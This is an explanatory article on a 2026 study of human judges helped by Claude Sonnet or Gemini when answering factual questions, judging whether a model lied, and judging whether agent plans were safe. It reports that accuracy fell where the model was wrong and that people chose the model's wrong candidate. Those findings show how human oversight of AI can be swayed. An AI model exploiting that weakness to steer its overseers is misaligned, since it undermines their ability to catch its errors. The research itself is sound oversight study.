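People who judge AI output for a living may soon use AI to help them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Participants answered factual questions and judged, for example, whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was safe.

Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. A third group worked with Google's Gemini, which split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Three people judged each question under each condition, and the researchers took their most common answer.

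The table shows how often that answer was right. The figures for questions the model got right follow from the paper's other percentages.

| | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% |
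| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% |

In the fall from 36.7% to 20.6%, "wrong" refers to the answer Sonnet gave when it worked alone, not to the advice people saw, so 20.6% isn't the share of bad advice they caught. On two of the eight sets of questions, the model working alone could search the web, but the assistants could not. This may help explain why accuracy was 26 points lower with the candidate answers on one of these sets, a test of factual search questions. People without help may have looked the answers up, though nobody recorded whether they did.

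The study also doesn't establish that the assistance caused the fall. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and have no record that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people answered the questions about agents' plans without help. They correctly judged 90% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81% and 85% in the two assisted groups. A few unusually careful people could account for much of that difference.

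Still, accuracy fell by about 15 points where either model was wrong and rose where it was right, though the overall figures show almost no sign of this. We would expect this pattern if people moved towards the model's answers whether or not they were correct.

Offering alternatives did little to stop people from choosing wrong answers. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the questions about lying, and 16% on a set about which reply people preferred. Picking at random would have done better, since there were at most three candidates. Either people chose the wrong answer for the same reasons the model did, or the reasons given for it were more persuasive. Gemini left people little to work out themselves. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

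On 12.7% of all the questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached 78% accuracy, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried many rules based on how confident the people and the models were. On average, even the best rule for each combination of questions and settings did 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was more accurate.

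People may make more of their own corrections when AI shows them evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and others in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Citations also helped in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked whether court filings met legal requirements. With an assistant that supplied citations, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance of a debt and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment. More of their positive findings were right, with no sign that they missed more. However, they were checking filings rather than AI answers, which may contain claims that no document supports.
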